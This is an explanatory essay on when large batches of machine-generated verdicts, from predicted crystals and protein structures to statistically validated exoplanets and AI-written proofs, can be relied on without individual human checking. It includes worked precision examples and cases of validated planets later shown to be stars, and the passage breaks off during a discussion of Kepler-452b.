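# When bulk machine verdicts should count as established findings without case-by-case human checking

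## What is a bulk machine verdict, and what would make it an established finding?

Scientific software now produces millions of verdicts, for example by classifying a periodic dip in a star's light as a planet, predicting a protein's shape or rating a crystal as stable. AI systems that write papers and proofs add many other kinds of claims. People can check only a small part of this output. Much of the rest enters databases, and then other people's work, because there is some general reason to trust the program. Astronomers, biologists and materials scientists have had to decide which reasons are good enough for which purposes, and the people who supervise AI systems now face the same decision.

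### More output than anyone can check

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reported 2.2 million crystal structures found with GNoME, a family of neural networks that predict a crystal's energy. Calculations indicated that each was stable, meaning it would not break down into a lower-energy mixture of the materials then on record. When the new crystals were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. A single new stable crystal can take months of experiments, according to Merchant and Cubuk (2023) in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) took only three days to try 16 predicted crystals, and made 7. They had chosen the 16 using a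 score that estimates how easily a laboratory can make a compound. At that pace, one laboratory would need almost two centuries to try all 381,000.

For proteins the gap is wider, with nearly a thousand predicted structures for every experimental one. The AlphaFold Database, a public collection of structures that the AlphaFold program predicted from amino-acid sequences, holds 241,070,489 structures in version 6, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*. Feng, Balasubramaniyan and colleagues (2026) report in *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive* that the Protein Data Bank, the archive for experimentally determined structures, opened in 1971 with seven entries and now has more than 250,000. About 60,000 structural biologists contributed them over nearly 55 years, according to *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research*.

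AI research agents are more recent. Pal and Mueller (2026) report in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* that the Fully Automated Research System (FARS) began running on 12 February 2026 and wrote more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems on 6 October 2026 and had withdrawn three of them for errors by the next day.

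*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) states that a scientific community can filter what it receives only while the effort of checking one item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within its total capacity. Software has greatly increased the number of items but has not reduced the effort of checking each one to match. People must either leave most items unchecked or find a way to make one check cover many cases.

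### Verdicts, batches and findings

A *verdict* is a machine's classification or claim about one case, such as "this signal is a planet". A *batch* is the set of verdicts that one procedure issues and that people accept or reject by one rule, such as "accept every crystal whose calculated energy lies below that of its competitors". It is easy to mistake which verdicts belong to a batch. For example, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's 372 problems were what remained of about 4,000 that the company had put to its model. Judging how well the procedure performs requires all 4,000.

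An *established finding* is a claim that others may list, cite and build on without checking it again. It can still be false. For example, GNoME's crystals displaced at least 5,000 materials that two older databases had listed as stable.

### Why a good classifier can produce a bad list

The *base rate* is the share of true cases among all cases before the machine judges them. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the machine accepts, and the *false positive rate* is the share of false cases that it accepts. *Precision* is the share of accepted cases that are true. Someone who picks an entry from the accepted list depends on precision, which can be calculated from the other three quantities.

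Suppose the program judges a million cases, of which 1 percent, or 10,000, are true. It has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, so it accepts 9,500 of the true cases and 9,900 of the 990,000 false ones. Only 9,500 of the 19,400 accepted cases are true, which is a precision of 49 percent.

The program has nevertheless judged 989,600 of the million cases correctly, an accuracy of almost 99 percent. A program that rejected every case would score slightly better, with 990,000 correct. So when the thing being sought is rare, we can learn almost nothing about the list from overall accuracy.

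If *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With the same program and a different mixture of cases, the result changes completely:

| Base rate | True cases accepted | False cases accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 950 | 9,990 | 9 percent |
| 1 percent | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49 percent |
| 10 percent | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91 percent |
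| 50 percent | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99 percent |

When the program accepts a case, the odds that the case is true are multiplied by *s*/*f*, which is 95 here. Odds of 1 to 99 become 95 to 99, a little worse than even, and odds of 1 to 9 become 95 to 9. The makers of a list can therefore improve its precision by feeding the program more promising candidates or by lowering its false positive rate. If true cases are rare, that rate has to be very low. Reaching 99 percent precision at a base rate of 1 percent, with sensitivity unchanged, would require lowering it from one in a hundred to about one in ten thousand.

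Merchant and colleagues call precision the "hit rate". When their networks selected crystals from full structures, fewer than 6 percent of the selections passed the follow-up check in the first round, and more than 80 percent did after six rounds. The rate in earlier work was 1 percent. The check was itself a calculation using density functional theory, which approximates a material's energy from quantum mechanics. The 80 percent therefore measures agreement with a calculation, not how many of the crystals a laboratory can make. Every precision figure depends on the standard used to judge which selections are correct, so a reader needs to know that standard to interpret the figure.

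Many programs also attach a probability to each verdict. A program is *calibrated* if these probabilities match observed frequencies, so that of the cases it gives 99 percent, 99 in 100 are true. A program can lose its calibration without any change to its code if the base rate changes. Suppose the developers calibrate the program above on a test collection in which half the cases are true. Its acceptances there are right 99 percent of the time, so it gives each one a probability of 99 percent. If they then run it on the population with a base rate of 1 percent without recalibrating it, it still gives each acceptance 99 percent, but only 49 percent of them are right.

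The false positive rate in the example is 1 percent. This differs from the *false positive probability*, the calculated probability that a particular accepted case is false, which is 51 percent for an entry about which nothing else is known. Astronomers compare the false positive probability with a threshold when they accept a planet without a second kind of observation. Statisticians who work with whole lists instead try to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false entries.

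### Three ways to support a verdict

A person can check a verdict by examining the case. Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave several AI systems ten research-level mathematics problems and published referee reports on the solutions. Such an examination gives direct evidence about the verdict, but it takes about as much work for the thousandth case as for the first. According to Ma, it takes even more, because every further reader who wants to be sure has to reconstruct the argument from the prose again. Human examination is also imperfect. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites the 2015 project in which only 36 percent of psychology studies replicated with statistically significant results, even though people had designed, run and reviewed those studies at human speed.

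A machine can also check the case by a procedure that experts know to be sound, meaning that it never passes a false result. The clearest example is Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. One of the October manuscripts proves in 199 pages that the zeta function, which governs the spacing of the prime numbers, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. The formal statement of this result takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so Leech and colleagues see little room for trickery. A person who trusts Lean only has to read those nine lines to know what has been proved.

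Somebody still has to read the nine lines. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) explains that formal verification establishes that a proof follows from the encoded statement, but a human must judge whether that statement is the intended problem. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formalized statements matched the intended problems. OpenAI had formalized 300 main results out of the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), so only some results in the release had a sound check behind them. Sound checks are scarce outside mathematics. For example, even an excellent physical simulation may pass a crystal that no laboratory can make.

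The remaining way to support the verdicts is to have people check a sample, count the errors and apply that error rate to the unchecked cases. An unchecked verdict then has little support beyond its score and its membership of the batch. Outside mathematics, this is the only kind of support that can keep up with the number of verdicts a program produces. It also raises most of the hard questions, because it works only if the checked cases resemble the unchecked ones and the check is more reliable than the program.

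Neither condition holds automatically. The 736 crystals that other laboratories had made are encouraging, but they are not a sample in the required sense, because chemists chose them for their own reasons and the count leaves out failed attempts. We therefore can't get a success rate by dividing 736 by 381,000, or from the fact that all 736 exist. The same caution applies to the October manuscripts. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 of the 722 and 14 others had needed repairs, 2.4 percent in total. That counts only the faulty papers people had found so far among those they had opened, so the true share could be a good deal higher.

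DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, reject everything short of human examination, at least for mathematics. They hold, as they did with Alan Perlis in 1979, that people come to believe a theorem only after mathematicians have read it, criticized it, generalized it and absorbed it into their working culture. A mass release of machine proofs, they argue, uses up the attention this process needs. Their argument is persuasive about understanding, which no certificate supplies, but weaker about reliance. A mathematician who needs a lemma to be true can use one that Lean has verified, provided the statement is the right one, even if no one has studied the proof. Applied to science at large, their standard would also exclude nearly all of the AlphaFold Database, which no community of readers will ever absorb entry by entry.

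### What acceptance permits

How much support a verdict needs depends on what people do with it. Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term "verification debt" for validation work still outstanding when people rely on a claim. In their account, an unchecked idea creates no debt while it stays visibly provisional, but it does once somebody uses it in a further claim or decision.

The least demanding use of a machine verdict is as an entry in a catalogue. Google DeepMind gave 380,000 of GNoME's predictions to the Materials Project, an open database, as candidates for laboratories to try. Even the list with 49 percent precision would be valuable for that purpose, because a chemist working through it would succeed about half the time, compared with once in a hundred when picking blindly. Catalogues are also easy to revise. Between versions 4 and 6, the AlphaFold Database dropped more than 39 million entries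 because the sequence database it draws on had retired the underlying records.

Population statistics, such as an estimate of how common something is, can be accurate despite many false entries if the false positive rate is known. In the worked example, a statistician sees 19,400 acceptances. If all million cases were false, the expected number would be 10,000, so the surplus is 9,400. Each true case raises the expected count by 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94, and 9,400 divided by 0.94 gives 10,000, the correct number of true cases. The statistician doesn't need to know which entries are true. But the estimate is sensitive to errors in the assumed false positive rate. If the real rate is 1.2 percent and the statistician believes it is 1 percent, the estimate is about 12,100, too high by a fifth.

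A verdict needs much stronger support when it is used as a premise about one case, because errors no longer average out. Of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew, one contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two failed because they used its construction. Another paper in the release, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If a conclusion needs three verdicts, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 86 percent.

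Verdicts can also become training data. GNoME improved in this way over six rounds, but its developers fed back energies calculated separately with density functional theory rather than the networks' own guesses. When developers train a new model on unchecked verdicts, it learns the errors too. Agreement between the old and new models is then poor evidence, because one has learned from the other.

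### Scalable oversight

AI safety researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods people can use to supervise AI work that is too plentiful or too hard for them to check directly. When there is too much work, the supervisor, like the materials scientist with 381,000 crystals, can examine only a few outputs properly and needs a rule for deciding what happens to the rest. If the work is too hard, the supervisor may be unable to tell right from wrong even in the outputs they do examine, which puts the measured error rate in doubt too.

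Pal and Mueller's study of FARS shows both difficulties on a small scale. They used the first 103 papers, along with an automated reviewer's scores and comments, to build a visual tool that points human readers to the papers most in need of attention. They say explicitly that the tool does not validate any claim and that automated reviewers may reproduce the errors they are supposed to catch. About three quarters of the papers scored between 5.0 and 6.0, so the scores alone are a poor guide to which papers a person should open.

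Estimates of how fast the problem will grow are rough. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* calls the distance between scientific output and people's ability to verify it the "verification gap". Its estimate uses measurements by the evaluator METR, which found that the length of tasks AI agents complete half the time doubled every four to seven months. If that continued for five years while human checking capacity stayed the same, the gap would grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000. This calculation assumes that the work of checking a task grows in proportion to the task's length, which may not be true. Lean, for example, checks the proof itself, and the statement left for a person to check may be no longer for a long proof than for a short one. The assumption is easier to defend for claims that lack a sound check like Lean's.

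## How do astronomers accept a planet without detecting it a second way?

When a planet crosses the face of its star as seen from Earth, it blocks a little of the star's light, and the dip repeats every orbit. Astronomers call the crossing a *transit*. The fraction of light lost is roughly the square of the ratio between the planet's radius and the star's, or about 1 percent for a planet like Jupiter crossing a star like the Sun and less than 0.01 percent for one like Earth. The Kepler space telescope monitored nearly 200,000 stars for these dips over four years. Its successor, TESS, surveys nearer and brighter stars across almost the whole sky. Software finds the dips easily, but things other than planets can also cause them.

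### What can imitate a transit

Most signals that imitate a planet come from eclipsing binaries, pairs of stars that pass in front of each other. The target star may itself be such a pair, with one star only grazing the edge of the other and producing a shallow dip. The pair can also lie in front of the target, far behind it, or in orbit around it as part of a triple system, so close to it on the sky that the telescope blends their light. Suppose a background pair contributes 0.2 percent of the combined light and dims by half during an eclipse. The total falls by 0.1 percent, the same drop that a planet slightly smaller than Neptune would cause by crossing a Sun-like star. This blending is worse for TESS than it was for Kepler, because each TESS pixel covers about 28 times as much sky.

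Other dips come from the instrument. Temperature changes, cosmic rays and routine spacecraft adjustments can all leave signals that look periodic. *False Positive Probabilities for All Kepler Objects of Interest* (Morton, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) mentions a candidate that seemed to circle a small star every 0.99 days. The most likely source was an eclipsing binary elsewhere in the sky, with a period of 1.99 days, whose signal had leaked along a column of the detector.

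Software can catch many of these cases from the light measurements alone. Two similar stars that eclipse each other produce dips that alternate in depth. A second, shallower dip at another point in the orbit suggests a companion that gives off its own light. If the centre of the blurred light shifts during the dip, another star is probably responsible. A signal that passes these tests becomes a candidate.

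### Why most candidates never get a second detection

Until Kepler, every transit survey required a measurement of the star's wobble before announcing a planet. A planet pulls its star back and forth, and this motion shifts the lines in the star's spectrum by an amount that depends on the planet's mass. An eclipsing star would pull far harder, so the measurement distinguishes it from a planet. Astronomers call this *confirmation* because a second, independent kind of observation supports the first. They can also confirm some planets that share a star, because the planets' pull on one another makes their transits run early or late.

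Both methods work only when the effect is strong enough to measure. Jupiter moves the Sun at about 12 metres per second, but Earth moves it at only about 9 centimetres per second. Kepler's candidates were mostly small planets. Armstrong, Gamper and Damoulas (2020) note in *Exoplanet Validation with Machine Learning* that most of the candidates' stars are fainter than magnitude 14, which is more than a thousand times too faint for the naked eye. Spectrographs collect too little light from such a star to reveal a small planet's pull. Astronomers therefore had thousands of good candidates and no prospect of confirming most of them.

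### The false positive probability, step by step

Statistical validation replaces the second detection with a calculation. Astronomers list everything that could have caused the dip in the star's brightness, then calculate the probability that something other than a planet caused it.

Morton and colleagues used a program called vespa, which first fits a trapezoid to the dip. A small planet moves fully onto the star's disc quickly, so its dip has steep sides and a flat bottom, whereas a grazing pair of stars produces a dip closer to a V. For each possible cause, vespa then simulates many systems that match what astronomers know about the target star and fits trapezoids to their dips. It discards any system that existing observations rule out, such as a binary whose second eclipse would have been visible.

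Each scenario now gets two numbers. The *prior*, π, is how common the scenario is before anyone considers the shape of the dip. The *likelihood*, *L*, measures how well the simulated dips match the observed one. Their product is the scenario's weight, and

false positive probability = (sum of π*L* over the false scenarios) / (sum of π*L* over all scenarios).

The following example takes its priors from Armstrong and colleagues, who estimate that 3.08 percent of Kepler's target stars have a transiting planet that Kepler could detect and that 0.48 percent are eclipsing binaries with suitable periods. For a triple system, they multiply the eclipsing binary figure by 0.48, the share of stars with any companion. For the background prior, they assume a 1 percent chance that the dip comes from an unseen background star. The likelihoods are invented, and the planet's is set to 1 because only the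 ratios matter.

| Scenario | Prior | Likelihood | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet crossing the target star | 0.0308 | 1 | 0.030800 |
| Target star is an eclipsing binary | 0.0048 | 0.01 | 0.000048 |
| Eclipsing binary bound to the target | 0.0023 | 0.05 | 0.000115 |
| Eclipsing binary in the background | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.000025 |

The false scenarios account for 0.000188 of the total weight of 0.030988, so the false positive probability is 0.6 percent. It would be 19 percent if all four likelihoods were equal, meaning that the shape of the dip did not help tell the scenarios apart. The candidate starts with good odds because detectable planets are more common than eclipsing binaries, and the shape of the dip improves those odds. The result can also be sensitive to a single likelihood. Raising the likelihood of the bound binary from 0.05 to 0.15 increases the false positive probability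 to 1.3 percent.

A formula like this divides all the probability among the listed scenarios, so an unlisted cause gets none. Morton and colleagues partly addressed this by adding two artificial scenarios, one for dips that are too box-shaped and one for dips that last too long to fit the simulated planets. They gave each a prior of 0.00005, or about ten cases among Kepler's 200,000 stars. The "too long" scenario ranked as the most probable explanation for 526 signals that the Kepler team had already rejected.

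Vespa can't determine whether a faint signal is just noise, so Morton and colleagues trusted its results only for strong signals that had passed Kepler's other tests and almost certainly came from the target star. Vespa also can't distinguish brown dwarfs, which are between planets and stars in mass, from giant planets, because they are about the same size.

### 1,284 planets at once

Morton and colleagues ran vespa on nearly the whole Kepler catalogue and obtained a result for 7,056 objects. Each object took about 30 minutes on one processor core, so the full run would take roughly a day on 200 cores. Of these objects, 1,935 had a reliable false positive probability below 1 percent, and 1,284 of those were planets that nobody had previously confirmed or validated. Another 428 candidates had a probability above 90 percent and were probably false positives.

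Morton and colleagues call the 1 percent threshold "clearly an arbitrary choice" and point to precedent, since two earlier groups had used it, one of them for more than 800 planets. By 2020, Armstrong and colleagues described it as the commonly accepted threshold. Astronomers who work with TESS often use two limits instead, 1.5 percent for the combined probability of all false scenarios and 0.1 percent for those in which the dip comes from a known neighbouring star.

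A threshold on each planet's false positive probability also limits the expected number of errors on the whole list. That number is the sum of the probabilities, even if the errors tend to occur together. For 1,284 planets, each with a probability below 1 percent, we should expect fewer than 13 false ones. The expected number is probably much lower, because many of the planets are far below the threshold.

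The same addition gives an estimate of how many real planets the threshold excludes. The average false positive probability among the 2,857 signals with reliable results was 15.5 percent, which implies about 440 false positives. Fewer than 20 of those should be among the 1,935 accepted signals, so the 922 left out would contain more than 420 false positives and nearly 500 real planets.

These calculations all depend on the model being right. If triple star systems were three times as common as the model assumes, the true false positive probability would be higher than calculated for every candidate whose main alternative explanation is a triple system.

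Morton and colleagues tested the model against wobble measurements. Another team had monitored 129 giant-planet candidates and identified 45 planets, 63 eclipsing binaries of various kinds and 3 brown dwarfs, with 18 cases undecided. The median false positive probability was 0.004 percent for the confirmed planets that vespa could process and 97 percent for binaries in the target system. The three brown dwarfs also got low values, as expected. Four real planets scored above 50 percent, mostly because their transits did not occur at regular intervals.

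This is good evidence that vespa can separate planets from binaries, but it comes from giant planets, which pull hard enough on their stars for astronomers to measure. Most of the 1,284 are small. The calculation is needed most where it is hardest to check. (What happened when astronomers did manage to recheck some accepted planets is a separate story.)

### Why planets that share a star are easier to accept

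In *Validation of Kepler's Multiple Planet Candidates. II*, Lissauer, Marcy and colleagues (2014) had already given a simpler argument for stars with two or more candidates. It rests on the assumptions that false positives are distributed randomly among stars and that a star with a planet is no more likely than any other to show a false positive. Under these assumptions, false positives are rare, and they are rarer still on stars that already have another candidate.

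The group counted the equivalent of 140,016 well-observed stars, of which 1,303 had one candidate and 420 had several. It assumed, pessimistically, that 10 percent of the single candidates were false. On that assumption, about one star in 800 shows a false positive, and about 1,170 stars have exactly one real planet that Kepler detected. About one in 800 of those 1,170 stars, or about 1.4 stars, should also show a false positive and so look like a two-planet system. Other combinations add about 0.6 false candidates. The total is about 2 false candidates among the 1,054 that share a star with another candidate, so 99.8 percent of the 1,054 should be real.

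Lissauer and colleagues could test this reasoning because the Kepler team had already identified many false positives by other means. Among stars with a single signal, 1,017 of 2,499 signals (41 percent) were known to be false. The formulas used that rate to predict 25 to 29 false signals among the 1,167 that shared a star, depending on whether shallow eclipsing binaries counted. The actual number was 26. This is a better test than most bulk methods get, because people had found the errors independently. Vespa also gave candidates that shared a star a lower average false positive probability than single candidates, 8 percent compared with 21 percent, even though it made no allowance for the other candidates around the same star.

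False signals are only approximately random among stars, because background stars crowd together near the plane of the Milky Way and make several false signals at once more likely for a star there. Lissauer and colleagues observed six stars with two false positives each where the formulas predicted four or five, a difference that could be chance. They also declined to accept all 1,054 candidates on the 99.8 percent figure alone. A candidate had to have a strong signal with a flat-bottomed dip, come from the right spot on the sky, and belong to a system with stable orbits.

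This last condition led to the discovery that what is now called Kepler-132 is two stars. Two of its three candidates have periods of 6.18 and 6.42 days, and planets that close together could not survive around one star. Sharper images then showed a second star. All three candidates are probably planets, with the two close neighbours orbiting different stars, but nobody could tell which star each planet orbited. Lissauer and colleagues accepted them anyway, because they count a planet as real whichever star of a bound pair it orbits. Morton and colleagues do the same, but warn that a planet in such a pair may be considerably larger than listed.

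### Learning the difference from examples

By 2020, astronomers had used vespa to accept about 30 percent of all known exoplanets, and Armstrong and colleagues thought it unwise for so many results to depend on one program. They trained several machine-learning classifiers on 2,274 accepted planets and 6,059 false positives from Kepler. For each signal, the classifiers received 38 measurements, such as the depth of the dip and the temperature of the star, along with information about the dip's shape. A classifier learns which combinations of measurements are associated with planets, rather than simulating each scenario.

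The classifier's score has to be reweighted and calibrated before it can be treated as a probability and compared with 1 percent. It needs reweighting with priors like those in the table above because the developers chose the mixture in the training set, roughly one planet for every three false positives. Calibrating it at the 99 percent mark with a counting error below 1 percent takes about 10,000 known planets. Armstrong and colleagues had fewer than a quarter of that, so for most of their classifiers they added synthetic examples made by blending the measurements of similar real ones. Their main classifier, a Gaussian process, produces probabilities directly. Blending reduces the counting error but, as they acknowledge, can't remove a bias in the original examples.

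One such bias is plausible because the new classifiers were trained partly on the results of vespa, the program they were meant to check. About half of the known Kepler planets had entered the catalogue because vespa accepted them. When choosing which candidates to validate, Armstrong and colleagues excluded weak signals, signals unlike anything in the training set, and stars with a newly found neighbour bright enough to cause the dip. They validated 50 new planets, all of which vespa also accepted, and advised against relying on either method alone because the two gave different results for many other candidates.

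Training on simulated examples avoids the need for borrowed labels. RAVEN, a program for TESS candidates by Andreas Hadjigeorghiou, Armstrong and others, learns from simulated planets and eight kinds of simulated false positive that its developers inserted into real TESS measurements (Cowing 2025, *RAVEN*), so they know which signals are planets. They used real false positives for stellar variability and instrument noise, which are harder to simulate. The remaining risk is that some real signals are of a kind the simulations don't include.

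RAVEN validates a candidate if its radius is below eight times Earth's and its probability of being a planet exceeds 99 percent against each of eight false positive scenarios. Because the threshold applies to each scenario separately, a candidate that barely passed all eight comparisons could have a combined false positive probability of about 7.5 percent, although few candidates will be close to the limit on all eight. On 1,361 TESS candidates that astronomers had already classified, RAVEN's accuracy was 91 percent. With a lower threshold of 90 percent, 97 percent of the candidates it accepted were planets, and it found 66 percent of the planets in the set.

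### How much a "statistical" verdict depends on one star's data

Collier, Giacalone and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of High-Resolution Imaging on Statistical Validation of TESS Planet Candidates*, tested how far validation can rely on light measurements and general knowledge about stars by taking away some of the other evidence. They used TRICERATOPS, a program that weighs scenarios much as vespa does but also considers every known star near the target. For many candidates, astronomers had taken a sharp image of the star with a large telescope. Such an image shows how bright a neighbour could be, at each distance from the target, and still go unnoticed.

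Collier and colleagues calculated false positive probabilities for 443 candidates and validated 80 of them as planets, 68 of which had images. They then repeated the calculation for those 68 without the images, changing nothing else, and 49 of them (72 percent) no longer passed. All 22 planets smaller than 1.7 times Earth's radius failed, but only 2 of the 6 larger than four times Earth's radius did. For one small planet, TOI-4324 b, the false positive probability rose from less than one in a hundred million to 13 percent. All 49 went back to being possible planets, and none became a likely false positive.

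The images mattered because many stars have companions. A shallow dip may come from a small planet around the target star or from a larger one around a fainter companion whose light blends with the target's, and an image rules out many such companions. Unrelated background stars made little difference. All 49 planets failed again when Collier and colleagues restored only the probability that the images had removed from bound companions, but none failed when they restored only the probability removed from background stars.

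The 72 percent figure depends partly on what counts as a planet. TRICERATOPS treats a planet around a companion star as a false positive, while Morton and colleagues and Lissauer and colleagues would still call it a planet. Most of the probability that the images removed came from this case. If it had counted as a planet, fewer of the 49 might have needed their image, though the planets' sizes would have been less certain. The experiment also used only one program, on candidates that astronomers had often picked for imaging because they already looked promising. That selection can't explain why the same planet passes with its image and fails without it, but the percentage could differ in a less select group.

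These planets received special attention beyond the images. Of 133 candidates that met both numerical limits, Collier and colleagues dropped 13 because a catalogue or the star's irregular motion suggested a companion. They set aside 23 more because other teams were already studying them, and removed another 17 after closer examination, for reasons such as too few recorded transits or a slightly different orbit estimate that pushed the result over the limit.

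Smaller projects do more checks. In *TFAW survey II*, del Ser, Fors and colleagues (2022) validated six planets only after vespa and TRICERATOPS both gave false positive probabilities below 1 percent. They had also obtained new high-resolution images of the stars and checked photographs from the 1950s. If a star has moved since then, the old photographs may show whether another star lies behind its present position.

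*Two Validated Planets and 179 Candidates From a TESS Faint Star Transit Search* (2026) reports TRICERATOPS results calculated without images or observations from the ground. Nearly all the objects remained candidates, partly because of the missing data and partly because many are the size of giant planets. Radius alone can't distinguish a giant planet from a brown dwarf or a small star.

A validated planet has usually had a good deal of individual attention, even though it hasn't been detected a second way. The acceptance rule and the software can be applied to candidates in bulk, but for small TESS planets the decisive evidence is often an image that someone had to take by pointing a telescope at that one star. Only 264 of the 443 candidates had such an image.

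A catalogue's one-word label shows little of this. In 2020, the NASA Exoplanet Archive, the public database from which Armstrong and colleagues took their Kepler planets, labelled planets "confirmed" whether they had been detected a second way or had only passed a statistical threshold. To tell which kind a planet is, a reader has to look up how astronomers accepted it.

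## What happened when accepted planets were checked again?

Astronomers have since shown that at least eleven validated planets are really stars, or false signals caused by the light of other stars. They have also argued that a few more no longer meet the threshold, because noise could explain the signal. The original false positive probability, where it is on record, was usually far below 1 percent. The calculation had used incorrect information about the star or had left out the true explanation.

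### Six false planets from one catalogue

After 2013, the Kepler telescope observed a series of new parts of the sky under the name K2. In 2016, Ian Crossfield and colleagues used vespa, along with spectra and sharp images of the stars, to validate 104 K2 planets. A year later, two other groups showed that six of these were not planets.

| Planet | Stated false positive probability | Actual source of the dips |
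|---|---|---|
| K2-78b | below 0.31 percent | Neighbouring eclipsing binary, about 40 times fainter than the target |
| K2-82b | below 0.059 percent | Neighbouring eclipsing binary, about 60 times brighter than the target |
| K2-92b | below 0.12 percent | Neighbouring eclipsing binary, about 90 times fainter than the target |
| K2-51b | about 0.1 percent | Companion star with 0.15 times the Sun's mass |
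| K2-67b | about 0.1 percent | Companion star with 0.16 times the Sun's mass |
| K2-76b | about 0.01 percent | Companion star with 0.09 times the Sun's mass |

Even if all 104 planets had been exactly at the 1 percent limit, only about one should have been false. If the errors were independent, the chance of six or more false planets would be below one in a thousand, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation.

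The first three cases came to light because Cabrera, Barros and colleagues were looking for small, hot planets whose atmospheres they could study, as they report in *Disproval of the validated planets K2-78b, K2-82b, and K2-92b* (2017). K2-92b seemed promising, so they examined its star's light more closely. Software measures a star's brightness by adding up the light in a patch of pixels, called an aperture. When a planet crosses the target star, a larger aperture should make the dip in brightness slightly shallower, because it lets in light from other stars. K2-92b's dip instead deepened as the aperture grew. It vanished in the smallest aperture and was about 0.4 percent deep in the largest, compared with the published 0.03 percent. The dip came from a faint star 15 arcseconds away (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) that lost 35 percent of its light in each eclipse.

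The K2-78b signal had a similar cause. The dips attributed to K2-82b came from a bright neighbour, which also showed a second eclipse that no planet could produce. Crossfield's team had taken sharp images of all three targets, but the neighbours lay outside the images and the team did not consider them further. Cabrera and colleagues call the statistical study sound and attribute the errors to the incorrect assessment of neighbouring stars.

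Shporer, Zhou and colleagues found the other three while measuring the masses of giant planets with orbits longer than about ten days (*Three statistically validated K2 transiting warm Jupiter exoplanets confirmed as low-mass stars*, 2017). The host stars moved back and forth at 9 to 13 kilometres per second, roughly a thousand times as fast as Jupiter moves the Sun, which only the pull of another star could cause.

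A dip reveals the size of the orbiting object only relative to its star. For K2-51 and K2-67, poor brightness measurements had led the software to underestimate the star's size by 20 percent, which made the companion look smaller and more like a planet. The fitted model visibly did not match some of the measurements used to fit it. The original search had also missed a faint second eclipse at K2-67, perhaps because it assumed that both eclipses last equally long. On this elongated orbit, the second lasts 1.69 times as long as the first.

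K2-76b was the hardest to recognize as a star. It has 99 times Jupiter's mass but is slightly smaller than Jupiter, so even a perfect measurement of its size would not have distinguished it from a planet.

### Five more false planets

K2-256b came under suspicion after users of Celestia, a free space simulator, noticed that some new TESS candidates coincided with known eclipsing binaries. This prompted Tarrants and Mendes (2023), in *Refutation of K2-256b and Rejection of 130 Unconfirmed Transiting Planet Candidates*, to compare lists of candidates with a catalogue of binary stars from Gaia, a space telescope that measures the distances and motions of stars. About 78 arcseconds from K2-256, they found a binary some 60 times brighter, with the same 5.52-day period as K2-256b. The binary's light curve showed clear eclipses.

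Lehmann and Vanderburg (2024) independently reached the same conclusion in *Ephemeris Matching Reveals False Positive Validated and Candidate Planets*. They compared the periods and timing of K2 candidates with those of 12,322 repeating dips in the K2 data, looking for different stars that dimmed at the same times. As with K2-92b, the dip at K2-256 was deeper in a larger aperture. They explain that Vespa assumes the source of a signal lies close to the target, which was not the case here.

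K2-399 b had a warning sign before astronomers accepted it as a planet. Gaia gives each star a number for how badly its motion fits that of a single star. Values above 1.4 suggest an unseen companion, and K2-399 had 5.89. The astronomers who validated the planet in 2022 mentioned this value, but they were confident that the dip came from the target's position on the sky, and vespa gave a false positive probability of 0.078 percent.

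*K2-399 b is not a planet* (2024) reports that the star's velocity varied by several kilometres per second over 847 days, which revealed a companion star, but showed no sign of the pull expected from a planet with a period of 0.76 days. The dip was also more than ten times deeper in near-infrared light than in green light. A planet blocks nearly the same fraction of its star's light in every colour, so the dimming object had to be much redder than the main star. The most likely explanation is that the dip came from a pair of small red stars that eclipse each other while orbiting the main star, at nearly the same position on the sky.

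The remaining three are Kepler-854b, Kepler-840b and Kepler-699b. In *Revisiting Kepler Transiting Systems*, Niraula, Shporer and colleagues (2022) used Gaia's distances to recalculate the sizes of Kepler's host stars. If a star is farther away than astronomers thought, it must be larger to look as bright as it does, and anything crossing it must be larger too. The estimated radius of Kepler-854 rose from 1.25 to 2.56 times the Sun's, which doubled the estimated size of its supposed planet from 1.5 to 3 times Jupiter's. The companion's gravity stretches the star slightly, so the star's brightness varies as the two orbit each other. From this variation, Niraula and colleagues calculated that the companion's mass is about 102 times Jupiter's. A fourth object, Kepler-747b, is probably a star as well.

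### Is Kepler-452b a planet or noise?

Kepler-452b is a different kind of case, because nobody has shown that it is false. If it exists, it is about 1.6 times as wide as Earth and takes roughly a year to orbit a star much like the Sun. Its discoverers announced it in 2015 with a confidence of 99.76 percent. They had weighed a planet against eclipsing binaries, but Mullally, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *Kepler's Earth-like Planets Should Not Be Confirmed Without Independent Detection*, argue that the calculation needs a third term:

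probability of a planet = P(planet) / (P(planet) + P(eclipsing binary) + P(false alarm)).

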